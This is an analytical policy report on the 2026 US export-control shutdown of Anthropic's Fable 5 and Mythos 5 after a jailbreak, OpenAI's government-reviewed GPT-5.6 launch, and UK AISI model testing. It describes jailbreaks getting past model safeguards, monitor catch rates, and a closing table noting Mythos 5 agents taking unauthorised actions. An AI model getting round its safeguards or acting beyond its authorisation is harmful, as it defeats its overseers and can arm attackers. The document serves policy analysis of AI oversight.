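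Government testers, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak works for one specific task, and a universal one works for a wide range of dangerous tasks. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic disclosed at launch that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first test. It added that preventing them completely was probably impossible. Readers of the launch announcement could therefore expect someone to get past some of the safeguards eventually.

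The government also seems to have known the launch date. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times and heard no objection. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side, and a lack of objection does not show that officials approved the launch. Executive Order 14409 was a week old and its testing framework was two months away, so officials had no established way to approve a launch or reject one.

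Officials were meanwhile losing trust in Anthropic over who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, report that the company had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that the administration approved the list. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the developer had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some reports named as the company, denied any link to China. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

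That history may explain why a report about one jailbreak had such a large effect. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials imposed the order partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the order. If both accounts are right, Anthropic was responding to only one of the government's two concerns.

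### From a phone call to a shutdown in about a day

Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak in the days after launch, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan, the government heard about it on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and stressed that the hacking abilities of all frontier models were a concern, not just Anthropic's. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

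The administration and Anthropic describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to take Fable 5 down. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, wrote on X that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it. Anthropic did argue that the jailbreak was minor. The company may have thought it was having a technical discussion when officials were already deciding whether to act.

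Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived more than four hours after the 1 pm call. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the government had so far described its evidence only verbally. Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was behind the order, but it had no written finding to answer and no description of what would count as a fix.

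### Why everyone lost access

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The order used this rule, so it applied to a company in Paris, a French student in Boston, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it.

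Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Many people also use Claude without an Anthropic account (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Their employer's sales software or coding tool sends the request, and Anthropic may not know who typed it. To comply without a full shutdown, Anthropic would have needed every such customer to check the nationality of its own staff and contractors first.

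Officials seem to have understood this. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that Amodei read the letter, realised the models would have to go offline, and called Lutnick, who said that was the goal. The reference to foreigners therefore seems to reflect the power Commerce had more than the result it wanted. Export law lets the department control what goes to foreigners, but gives it no obvious way to take a product away from Americans.

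### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Officials feared that the jailbreak would give outsiders some of Mythos's hacking ability. In his letter, Lutnick mentioned the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not reach Mythos's level. On this view, what Amazon got out of Fable 5 mattered less than what a more determined attacker might get by building on the same method.

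Anthropic's reply addressed Amazon's findings, in which Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight other models it tried could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models, which remained available after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

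Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to lose, but outside experts mostly agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the contents. More than 80 security executives and researchers, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. According to Quartz (2026), they wrote that the controls had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

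Anthropic also objected to the standard that the order implied. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak is enough to recall a model, no developer could keep a frontier model on sale, because nobody knows how to make one that resists every attempt. Requiring safeguards that users cannot bypass would therefore amount to a ban. According to Herrera and Nolan, press accounts said officials had asked for such safeguards.

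The government's position still had some basis. Anthropic had spent two months warning that Mythos was too dangerous for the public, then released almost the same model behind safeguards that Amazon partly bypassed within days. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who remarked that if you "describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe you. On 12 June officials could not be sure that the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic claimed, so they had good reason to demand a quick investigation and a fix. The public evidence gives much weaker support for shutting the model down before anyone had compared Amazon's results with what other models could do.

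The jailbreak does less to explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. That model had no safeguards against hacking, because its users were vetted defenders who needed those functions, so officials learned nothing new about it from a way around Fable's safeguards. Including Mythos 5 makes more sense if they were also worried about who was on Anthropic's list of approved users.

### Who decided, and on what tests

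Trump personally authorised the order and put Lutnick in charge of the response, according to Quartz, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Transformer, citing Politico, names seven officials who took part in the discussions: Lutnick, Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, three White House aides, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export office. Chris Fall, CAISI's director at the time, was not among them, though he reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. Fall began technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, when the models had been offline for more than two days.

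Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Bessent had no direct responsibility for testing AI, but Amazon's warning went to him because he had led the response to Mythos and companies trusted him.

CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 a few days before the shutdown. Transformer thought the testing mattered little, but Kessler suggested otherwise to a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the decision, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks, and when members asked who had carried out the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. A US official also told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it saw that the issue needed attention.

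Both descriptions could be accurate. CAISI may have measured the model's abilities before the launch without saying that the jailbreak justified a recall. Any test of the jailbreak must have been quick, since only about a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the order. That might be long enough to repeat Amazon's demonstration and perhaps try it on a few other models. The government has not said publicly whether anyone made that comparison with other models, which was the main point in dispute.

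### The legal tool

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a notice from its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) telling one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) explains that BIS often uses such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. The letters are confidential and can be issued quickly. Kessler told the House committee that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need the sign-off that other departments give to export licences.

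Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

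The military-intelligence rule addresses the risk the government feared, but it is a poor fit for an order this broad. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for applying the rule to every foreigner in the world. Taken literally, the order required AISI's British testers, who had just helped Anthropic check the safeguards, to have a licence to use the model.

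The emerging-technology power has a procedural problem. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act. Kessler later answered that is-informed letters need no such review. He may be right about the letters, but that does not obviously settle whether Commerce can treat a model as an emerging technology without going through the act's process.

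The biggest legal question is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. When someone abroad sends Fable 5 a question, the model runs on computers that Anthropic controls, and the user receives only the answer, not the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use, and Mayer Brown reasons that lawmakers would hardly need the bill if BIS already had that power.

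Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the arguments that Commerce could make. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. Commerce could respond that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers, and that enough answers would transfer some of the technology out of the country. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese companies use distillation.

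The essay draws a close comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. An expert can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source from object code, but the rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. It would be odd to treat a chat with a model as a release because someone might, with even more effort, reconstruct part of the model from it. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a particular answer could instead count as controlled technology if it is necessary for building a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves and did not name any such item.

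Commerce would have a stronger case with employees who handle the weights, because the weights are the technology. A Biden-era rule would have put the weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Herrera and Nolan add that the letter could also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, since courts have treated published code as speech.

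Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company and Anthropic customer, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It used Fable 5 to build and run its platform and has employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it argued that Commerce had exceeded what the 2018 act and other laws allow. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and there is no known ruling in the case. A judge might now consider the dispute over, although Legion could reply that Lutnick kept the right to restore the restrictions.

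The legal weakness made little practical difference in June. Anthropic could have challenged the order, but it would have had to keep the models offline or risk prosecution while it waited for a ruling. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the executive order's voluntary process. Developers will probably take that warning seriously even if their lawyers expect to eventually win in court.

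### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the first weekend, including Logan Graham, whose team tests the company's models for dangers, and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. Tom Brown, a co-founder, spoke repeatedly with Lutnick and Cairncross. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June, but Politico reported on 18 June that the two sides were working on a deal. Wingrove and Metz (2026) write in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Amodei's hands-off role in the negotiations helped reduce friction.

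The first concession came on 26 June, when Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. About 200 firms had used Mythos earlier in the month, so many of them had to keep waiting. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that every organisation on the list was American.

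Fable 5 took longer because its return depended on the safeguards. Anthropic first told officials that it had already solved the problem and was fine-tuning further changes. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged those changes inadequate and got the company to do more. CAISI therefore seems to have had much more influence on how the order ended than on whether to impose it, since the government needed people who could test a fix once the talks turned to whether it worked.

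Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. It also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", though CAISI has not published its own account. If CAISI did rate the old safeguards that highly, this would support Anthropic's view that they were sound overall, but they could still have had a gap worth closing. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

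The government also wanted promises from Anthropic, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three from Lutnick's letter of 30 June: Anthropic would look for and fix security risks, work with the government on how to release current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement gives more detail. When a model significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, the company will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them. It will also tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, and provide computing power for government research.

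Some of this was already happening under Anthropic's 2024 testing agreement. The 18 days mainly added a faster way to report problems and more resources for testing. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Commerce can still reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, and that the letter gives no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

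### What a withdrawal costs

Fable 5 was a general-purpose product, and more than 95% of its early sessions triggered no safeguards. Most people who lost access were not using it for security work. Opus 4.8 stayed available, but Greenberg Traurig warns that a customer may have to check its contracts, data rules and internal approvals before sending the same work to another model. Some customers' software may also have kept calling Fable 5 until someone changed the settings.

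Contracts were little help to customers. Spencer Fane points out that the 18-day outage was longer than those for which suppliers normally offer credits, but shorter than those that let a customer cancel. Customers also had no notice or chance to comment before the order was issued or withdrawn. The firm advises them to ask for contract terms that cover shutdowns caused by a government, including help with moving to another model.

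The shutdown's effect on security is harder to measure. Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks while they still had thousands of flaws to find and repair. But the shutdown also prevented attackers from using Amazon's method on Fable 5 until the new classifier was ready. If Anthropic's comparison with eight other models is right, that benefit was very small. It would have been larger if someone had been close to a universal jailbreak, which AISI's early progress made at least conceivable.

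A narrower measure might have kept most of the benefit. Anthropic could have temporarily set its classifiers to block more coding and security requests while it worked on the permanent fix, leaving the model available for writing, research and office work. No public evidence shows that either side considered this on 12 June. A 90-minute deadline leaves little time to design and test such a change, so a developer would have to prepare it before launch.

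### What earlier agreement might have saved

Commerce's spokesman, Benno Kass, cited the first two weeks as evidence that the department had worked quickly. That may be fair for an unfamiliar problem involving at least six government bodies, but the two sides spent part of that time working out things they could have settled before 9 June.

A comparison with other models would have been the most useful evidence. Amazon's report existed by 11 June, and within a day or so Anthropic was able to say that GPT-5.5 could do the same work. If companies had agreed to send such reports to Anthropic and CAISI at the same time, with enough detail to repeat the result, CAISI could have run the comparison before Lutnick wrote his letter. A government result would have been more persuasive than Anthropic's claim. It might also have shown that Anthropic was wrong and given the company a written finding to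 act on.

Named contacts were nearly as important. The warning went from Amazon's chief executive to the Treasury, then to Commerce, and only later to a technical meeting that CAISI's director attended. If CAISI and Anthropic had each named someone who could be reached at night and at weekends, those two people could have started that meeting on 11 June instead of four days later. Anthropic has since promised a team that watches its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

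The two sides also had no shared criteria for how serious a jailbreak was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is now drafting a scale based on four questions:

- How much more can an attacker do than with existing tools?
- For how many different tasks does the method work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone else learn it?

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two criteria. It might score higher on effort, because Anthropic called the jailbreak relatively simple. The scale could have helped officials and the company see which of the four criteria they disagreed about, though it wouldn't have ended the argument. It would be more useful if each level had an agreed response, such as a repair within a week for a minor jailbreak and an immediate shutdown for a universal one that criminals were already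 using.

Agreed criteria for ending a restriction would probably have saved the most time. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick on 18 June which criteria Commerce would use to lift the order, how long that would take and who would decide. Anthropic seems to have been unsure of the criteria too, since CAISI and the NSA rejected its first changes. If a target had been set on the first day, such as blocking Amazon's method in 99% of attempts, Anthropic's engineers would have known when they were finished.

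Much of the 14-day wait for Mythos 5 looks avoidable. Officials had already approved 111 of the organisations using it, and could have exempted them in the original letter while investigating those added later. Fable 5 needed a new classifier and another round of tests, so it would have been offline for some time once the government insisted on a shutdown. Anthropic has not published when the classifier was ready, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 18 days the engineering took. A rule on who approves new Mythos users, and how quickly, might have prevented the quarrel over the Korean company, though no procedure would have removed the underlying distrust.

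## GPT-5.6: a launch staged at the government's request

OpenAI was preparing its next model, GPT-5.6, while Claude Fable 5 was offline. It came in three sizes: Sol, the strongest; Terra, which performed about as well as the older GPT-5.5 at half the price; and Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI released all three to about 20 government-approved organisations on 26 June 2026 and to everyone on 9 July. It staged the launch at the government's request, and no order required the 13-day wait. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

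### From briefings to an approved list

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 with the government about a month before 26 June, and that Altman held meetings at the White House in early June. The contacts therefore started before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic on 12 June. OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the launch, but it did not expect officials to approve each customer or the list to stop at around 20.

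The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. On Wednesday 24 June, Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Altman told OpenAI's staff about the limited preview the same day, according to The Information. In a memo on Thursday, he said that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The preview opened on Friday.

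A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results only partly support that. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a hacking test, while using about a third as many output tokens. But in OpenAI's tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, Sol found bugs and pieces of exploits without producing a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI rated it High for hacking, one level below Critical. Nobody published a definition of "Mythos-like", so another developer could not tell from this case whether its next model would qualify.

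Accounts of the approval process differ on how much power the government had. OpenAI's announcement mentioned only partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the company said that it sent names and officials gave feedback. Altman's memo called it approval. All three may describe the same exchange, since feedback from people who can delay a launch works much like a veto. None of them explains which office made the final decision, what it checked or whether it rejected anyone. Officials had some reason to review individual names because, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, approved organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards.

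### Company engineers in Washington

CAISI did the government's testing. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, and a source told Axios that they stayed there to answer questions. Altman told CNBC (2026) on 9 July that testers would report a finding, and OpenAI would either agree that it was a problem and propose a fix, or argue that the model was behaving as it should.

Such disagreements are quicker to settle when the engineers are nearby. Suppose a tester gets Sol to write code that probes a login page. Whether that is a failure depends on what OpenAI's policy allows and whether a second safeguard would have stopped the answer in the public version. Someone who built the system can answer both questions in minutes, and perhaps have a fix ready to test the next day. CAISI's small staff can hardly include a specialist on every company's safeguards.

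But these engineers also represented the company that wanted to launch. No public account suggests that they ran the government's tests or graded the results. Still, if CAISI relied on them to explain which results mattered, OpenAI could influence the findings without anyone intending it. CAISI could guard against this by recording each disputed result and why it accepted or rejected the company's explanation. Anthropic had also sent senior staff to Washington in June, so the summer's two largest cases both depended on company engineers. Smaller developers may not have such engineers, or may struggle to spare them for two weeks.

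### What changed before the public release

Altman told CNBC that OpenAI "made many changes through the process" but didn't say what they were. The company published two versions of its safety document, the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July. Comparing them gives some idea of what changed.

| Point | 26 June | 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking safeguards on Sol | "most robust yet", with no figure for how much they block | block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than on earlier models |
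| Wrongly blocked requests | feedback from the preview to reduce them | users can retry on a weaker model |
| Outside attempts at jailbreaks | mentioned briefly | separate accounts of tests by four private organisations and by AISI |
| Share of risky hacking cases the monitor caught in OpenAI's test | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Verified security users | identity checks | also stronger account security, and tighter limits on high-risk entities and places |

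The tenfold figure compares GPT-5.6 with earlier models, so part of the increase may already have been in place on 26 June. The increase is also surprising because the monitor's score barely changed. One explanation is that OpenAI began blocking kinds of request it used to allow, few of which appear in the test. That would make the model safer in some cases and more annoying in many others. The new limits on high-risk places fit the US government's concern about foreign users, but neither document attributes any change to the government.

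AISI's results are harder to reconcile with how officials had treated Fable 5. In every round of testing on GPT-5.6, AISI found at least one universal jailbreak for hacking, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking skill intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each one AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Fable 5 had gone offline less than four weeks earlier over a jailbreak that Anthropic described as narrow.

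One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI gave AISI the exact wording of its policies and let it read the safety monitor's reasoning, access a criminal would not have. Other possible reasons are that Sol seemed slightly weaker than Mythos 5 and that OpenAI had settled matters with officials before launching. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell which of these mattered. The outcome suggests that officials were not insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, though they may have done so earlier.

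### Could OpenAI have refused?

On paper, OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 without the government's permission. Executive Order 14409 rules out a compulsory licence, and after reports that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies". Yet *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself said it had received a green light. Lutnick had also written a week earlier that the government worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Companies that read both statements would probably plan for an approval process.

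They had also seen what could follow a refusal. The administration issued the export order after failing to get Anthropic to pause its release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Fable 5 was still offline when Lutnick and Altman spoke on 24 June. A request carries some pressure even without the threat of an order. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* observed that Anthropic could in theory have ignored a White House request, but that the government had leverage through the threat of a worse relationship.

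Fear of an order explains only part of what OpenAI did. It was already briefing officials before Fable 5 launched, and it had commercial reasons to want outside testing. Altman told CNBC that a company with powerful models has to be confident in its safety claims, "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast". The briefings look voluntary, and OpenAI might have agreed to a staged release even without that fear. The approved list of 20 customers looks much less voluntary, since OpenAI hadn't expected it and publicly objected.

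A request is also harder to challenge than an order. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited legal grounds, and one of Anthropic's customers sued within two weeks. A company left out of the GPT-5.6 preview had no written decision to appeal, and might never learn whether officials had rejected it or OpenAI had left it off the list.

By September, refusing a government review no longer seemed to be a serious option. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra. He noted that the process was voluntary, then added, "But we of course did it."

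### Licensing without a law

OpenAI defended the preview as the "strongest path to broader availability" but said it should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and partners abroad. The timing was roughly what the company had hoped for. The wait was shorter than Fable 5's 18 days under the export order, and customers didn't have to remove a model they had already built into their products. It is impossible to know whether a refusal would have led to a longer delay.

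Several critics, including Lee (2026) in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, called the arrangement licensing. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made the most specific complaint. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Ball has an interest in the matter, having announced a move to OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. But neither OpenAI nor the government published any criteria for the customers or the model, which is consistent with the complaint.

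The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, quotes Samuel Hammond's comparison of the process with CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. CFIUS works under a statute and to deadlines, but the GPT-5.6 process had neither, so a company had no protection if officials favoured a rival or took too long. Roytburg and Nolan report that Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had already described the government's approach as a "backdoor licensing regime".

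Few of these critics objected to testing itself. Asad Ramzanali, a former Biden technology official, told Axios that the administration's efforts were right in the circumstances, "but we should never have been here" (Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026)). That seems fair. Officials had good reason to examine a model that rivalled Mythos Preview on some tests, and they finished quickly. But they could have done the same work under written rules, and OpenAI would have known weeks earlier how many customers it could serve on launch day.

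### What the 13 days bought and cost

Axios reported GPT-5.6's clearance on 7 July, 11 days into the preview. For comparison, CAISI took about a week for its narrow test of Kimi K3 and three weeks for its broader test of GLM-5.2. Eleven days is long enough to run hacking tests and check some repairs, but short for a full review that starts from scratch. CAISI may have had a head start from the earlier briefings, though no public account gives the date it first had access to the model.

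More time would probably have turned up more jailbreaks, as AISI itself expected. AISI needed only hours to find one, so repairing and retesting must have taken up much of the work. Four private organisations had been attacking the safeguards since 3 June, 36 days before the public launch, and OpenAI reported that it had dealt with everything they found. Extra weeks would not have produced a model that nobody could jailbreak, so someone had to decide when the remaining risk was acceptable.

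OpenAI also had work left to do. On 26 June the company had judged its safeguards sufficient "for the preview period", not for a public release, though it may have worded the judgement that way only because the government had already asked for a preview. It still planned two more weeks of human testing, so the whole delay can't be attributed to the government.

The preview was also meant to show whether the safeguards got in the way of ordinary work. Twenty organisations are enough to catch common problems. If a fault affects one organisation in ten, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 runs into it, but the chance falls to 18% if the fault affects one in a hundred. The chosen partners also may not resemble the small firms and individuals who get access later.

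The delay took valuable selling time from OpenAI. Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's best public model for 56 days before GPT-6 Astra began to replace it. Sol would have had 69 days if OpenAI had launched it publicly on 26 June and not moved Astra's date, so the preview took up about 19% of that time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was back on sale for the last eight days of the delay.

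Customers also missed out on savings, mostly on routine work. A business that spent $100,000 a month on GPT-5.5 and could have moved everything to Terra at half the price would have saved about $22,000 over the 13 days. Some early testers apparently had to give the model up. Axios reports that Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, wrote after the public launch about losing access to GPT-5.6 and going "insane without it". Defenders who weren't on the list also had to wait for a tool that OpenAI considered better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking.

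Zvi, who disliked the process, thought the first few weeks of such a delay were mostly harmless, because releases often feel rushed and other preparations need the time anyway. OpenAI could also keep working on its next model while the release waited. A single delay of this length looks tolerable. It would be harder to accept if it grew to two months, or if it led to no more testing than OpenAI had already planned.

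### If several companies launched together

A list of 20 organisations is manageable. If an official needs four hours to check an organisation's owners, security and foreign staff, 20 checks take 80 hours, or two weeks of work for one person. With 20 organisations each, the five launches of mid-November 2026 would have required 100 checks, or two weeks of work for five people. With 200 each, about as many as used Mythos in early June, the checks would have taken 50 people two weeks.

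The real burden would be smaller, because some of those models were cheaper versions that might not need a preview, and the same banks and security firms would appear on several lists. Officials could check an organisation once and reuse the result, though they would have to update it as the organisation's owners and staff changed. A reusable list would also give the same organisations the newest models weeks before their competitors at every release.

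Even a fast and fair list of approved customers would cover only a tiny part of the market. Ball pointed out that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve whichever 100 companies the government allows. Approving customers one by one can work for a short first stage with a fixed end date, but OpenAI had no such date on 26 June. It expected a wider release within weeks, and the government said it supported that plan if further testing raised no concerns.

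## Britain and the EU: access for governments outside the United States

Britain's AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its public launch, but it has no legal right to see American models and relies on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 its access turned out to depend on the White House as well, when officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models first. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine a developer or order a model off the EU market, but there is little sign that it sees the most capable models early.

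### How AISI got access

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute that November, and leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models since. By the end of March 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, just over one a month, and had access agreements with the major developers, according to the science department's annual report, DSIT (2026).

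Accounts differ on how much the companies share. The AI Security Institute says it has "privileged access to their development approaches", while The Star reported that the institute's researchers get no information about how developers train the top models. Both could be true if the companies explain their safeguards but not their training methods. OpenAI let the institute read its safety monitor's reasoning on GPT-5.6.

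AISI has a budget of £66 million a year (about $88 million), compared with roughly $15 million for CAISI. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the government's 2025 spending review set aside £240 million for AISI, which would last about three and a half years at that rate. AISI also has priority use of Britain's public supercomputers and more than 100 technical staff, plus people working on policy and operations.

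AISI probably attracted these staff by having posts to fill, early access to models and plenty of computing power. Higher pay doesn't explain it, because staff other than senior leaders earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000), roughly the top of the ordinary US federal pay scale before bonuses. AISI can also recruit from abroad, whereas CAISI accepts only US citizens. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads AISI's red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses.

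AISI also has close links to the people who would act on its findings. Its interim director until this summer, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. Its technology chief, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister. AISI works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British companies and public bodies on defending their networks. AISI can measure what a new model does to a simulated company network, and the NCSC can then advise a water company or a hospital on how to respond. In the United States, CAISI and CISA could have divided the work this way in April, but CISA had no access to Mythos Preview and too few staff.

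These links survived a reorganisation in July. Andy Burnham's new government abolished the science department and moved AISI into the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Cybersecurity policy went to a different department, and Grace Carter of the software company Elastic asked in SC Magazine UK whether the two could stay coordinated. In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko warned that a reorganisation takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, 12 months would be four or five generations. Within a month of the reorganisation, the government appointed Henry de Zoete, an adviser who had helped to set up AISI, as its permanent director (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives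 to top team* (2026)).

### What AISI's tests found

The table lists what AISI has disclosed, or developers have disclosed about its work, for the main American models since April.

| Model | AISI's access | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | early; results public six days after the announcement | first model to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps |
| Claude Fable 5 | before launch | progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test |
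| Claude Mythos 5 | yes; start date not public | agents took actions that nobody had authorised |
| GPT-5.6 | before launch | a universal jailbreak in every round |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | none before launch | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | before launch | took over a network with no planted weakness |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | by 1 December, two weeks after launch | the same |

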